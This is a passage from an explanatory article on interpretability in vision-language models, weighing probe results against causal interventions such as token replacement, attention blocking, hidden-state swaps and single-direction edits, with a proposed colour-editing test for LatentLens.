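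Arrow direction gave a different result. Probes could recover it to some extent, but the model answered questions about it correctly only 53.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yoshida and colleagues counted any accuracy above chance as success and used the best position in each image layout, which favours positions that scored well by luck. Arrow direction is therefore a weaker example of unused information than shape.

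### Interventions that would show use

A word readout can miss information that the visual tokens contain. It also doesn't establish whether the model uses the information it finds. Testing that requires changing the visual tokens and observing the output, and some of the available interventions support stronger conclusions than others.

| Intervention | What an effect on the answer shows | Main weakness |
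|---|---|---|
| Replace tokens with an average token | The model needs something at those positions | Doesn't identify what it needs |
| Block attention to the tokens | The model needs that route at those layers | May disrupt the model in other ways |
| Swap in hidden states from another image | The content at those positions determines the answer | Everything else that differs between the images comes along |
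| Edit only the direction for one word | The model uses that direction | An oversized edit can create an effect that never occurs naturally |

An experiment that replaces visual tokens needs a comparison in which the same number of random tokens are replaced, as in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*. It also needs to test tokens outside the object. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, found that the visual tokens with the largest causal effect often lie outside the target region, which is consistent with the strips of position information in the background. A study that decodes only the patches inside a box could therefore miss the tokens that matter most. If replacing tokens has no effect, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information in them, because neighbouring patches can supply the same information. In Chameleon, text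 tokens could also get it from the marker after the image.

Blocking attention measures how much worse the model does without a route. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that this does not establish whether the model normally uses the route, so it adds swaps between matched images. A well-designed swap can also identify what the hidden state carries. Cui and colleagues showed Qwen2-VL-7B three coloured squares in a row and asked about the leftmost, which was red. They then replaced the hidden state at the last position with one from a run on different colours, where the answer was the third square, which was black. With the swap at layers 20 to 22, the model answered "blue", the colour of the third square in its own picture, so the transferred state carried the square's position and not its colour. With the swap at layer 23 or later, the model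 answered "black".

None of these tests shows that the model uses the particular word a lens returned. To show that, researchers have to edit the word's own direction, as in the replacement of "tractor" by "revolver" described earlier. LatentLens has had no behavioural test of this kind. One could take patches for which a lens returns "red", change only the component that separates "red" from "blue" at that layer, and ask the model for the object's colour. If the answer became "blue" while the rest of the description stayed the same, and an edit of equal length in a random direction did nothing, that would show that the model uses the word. Repeating the edit at each layer would show where the model stops using it.
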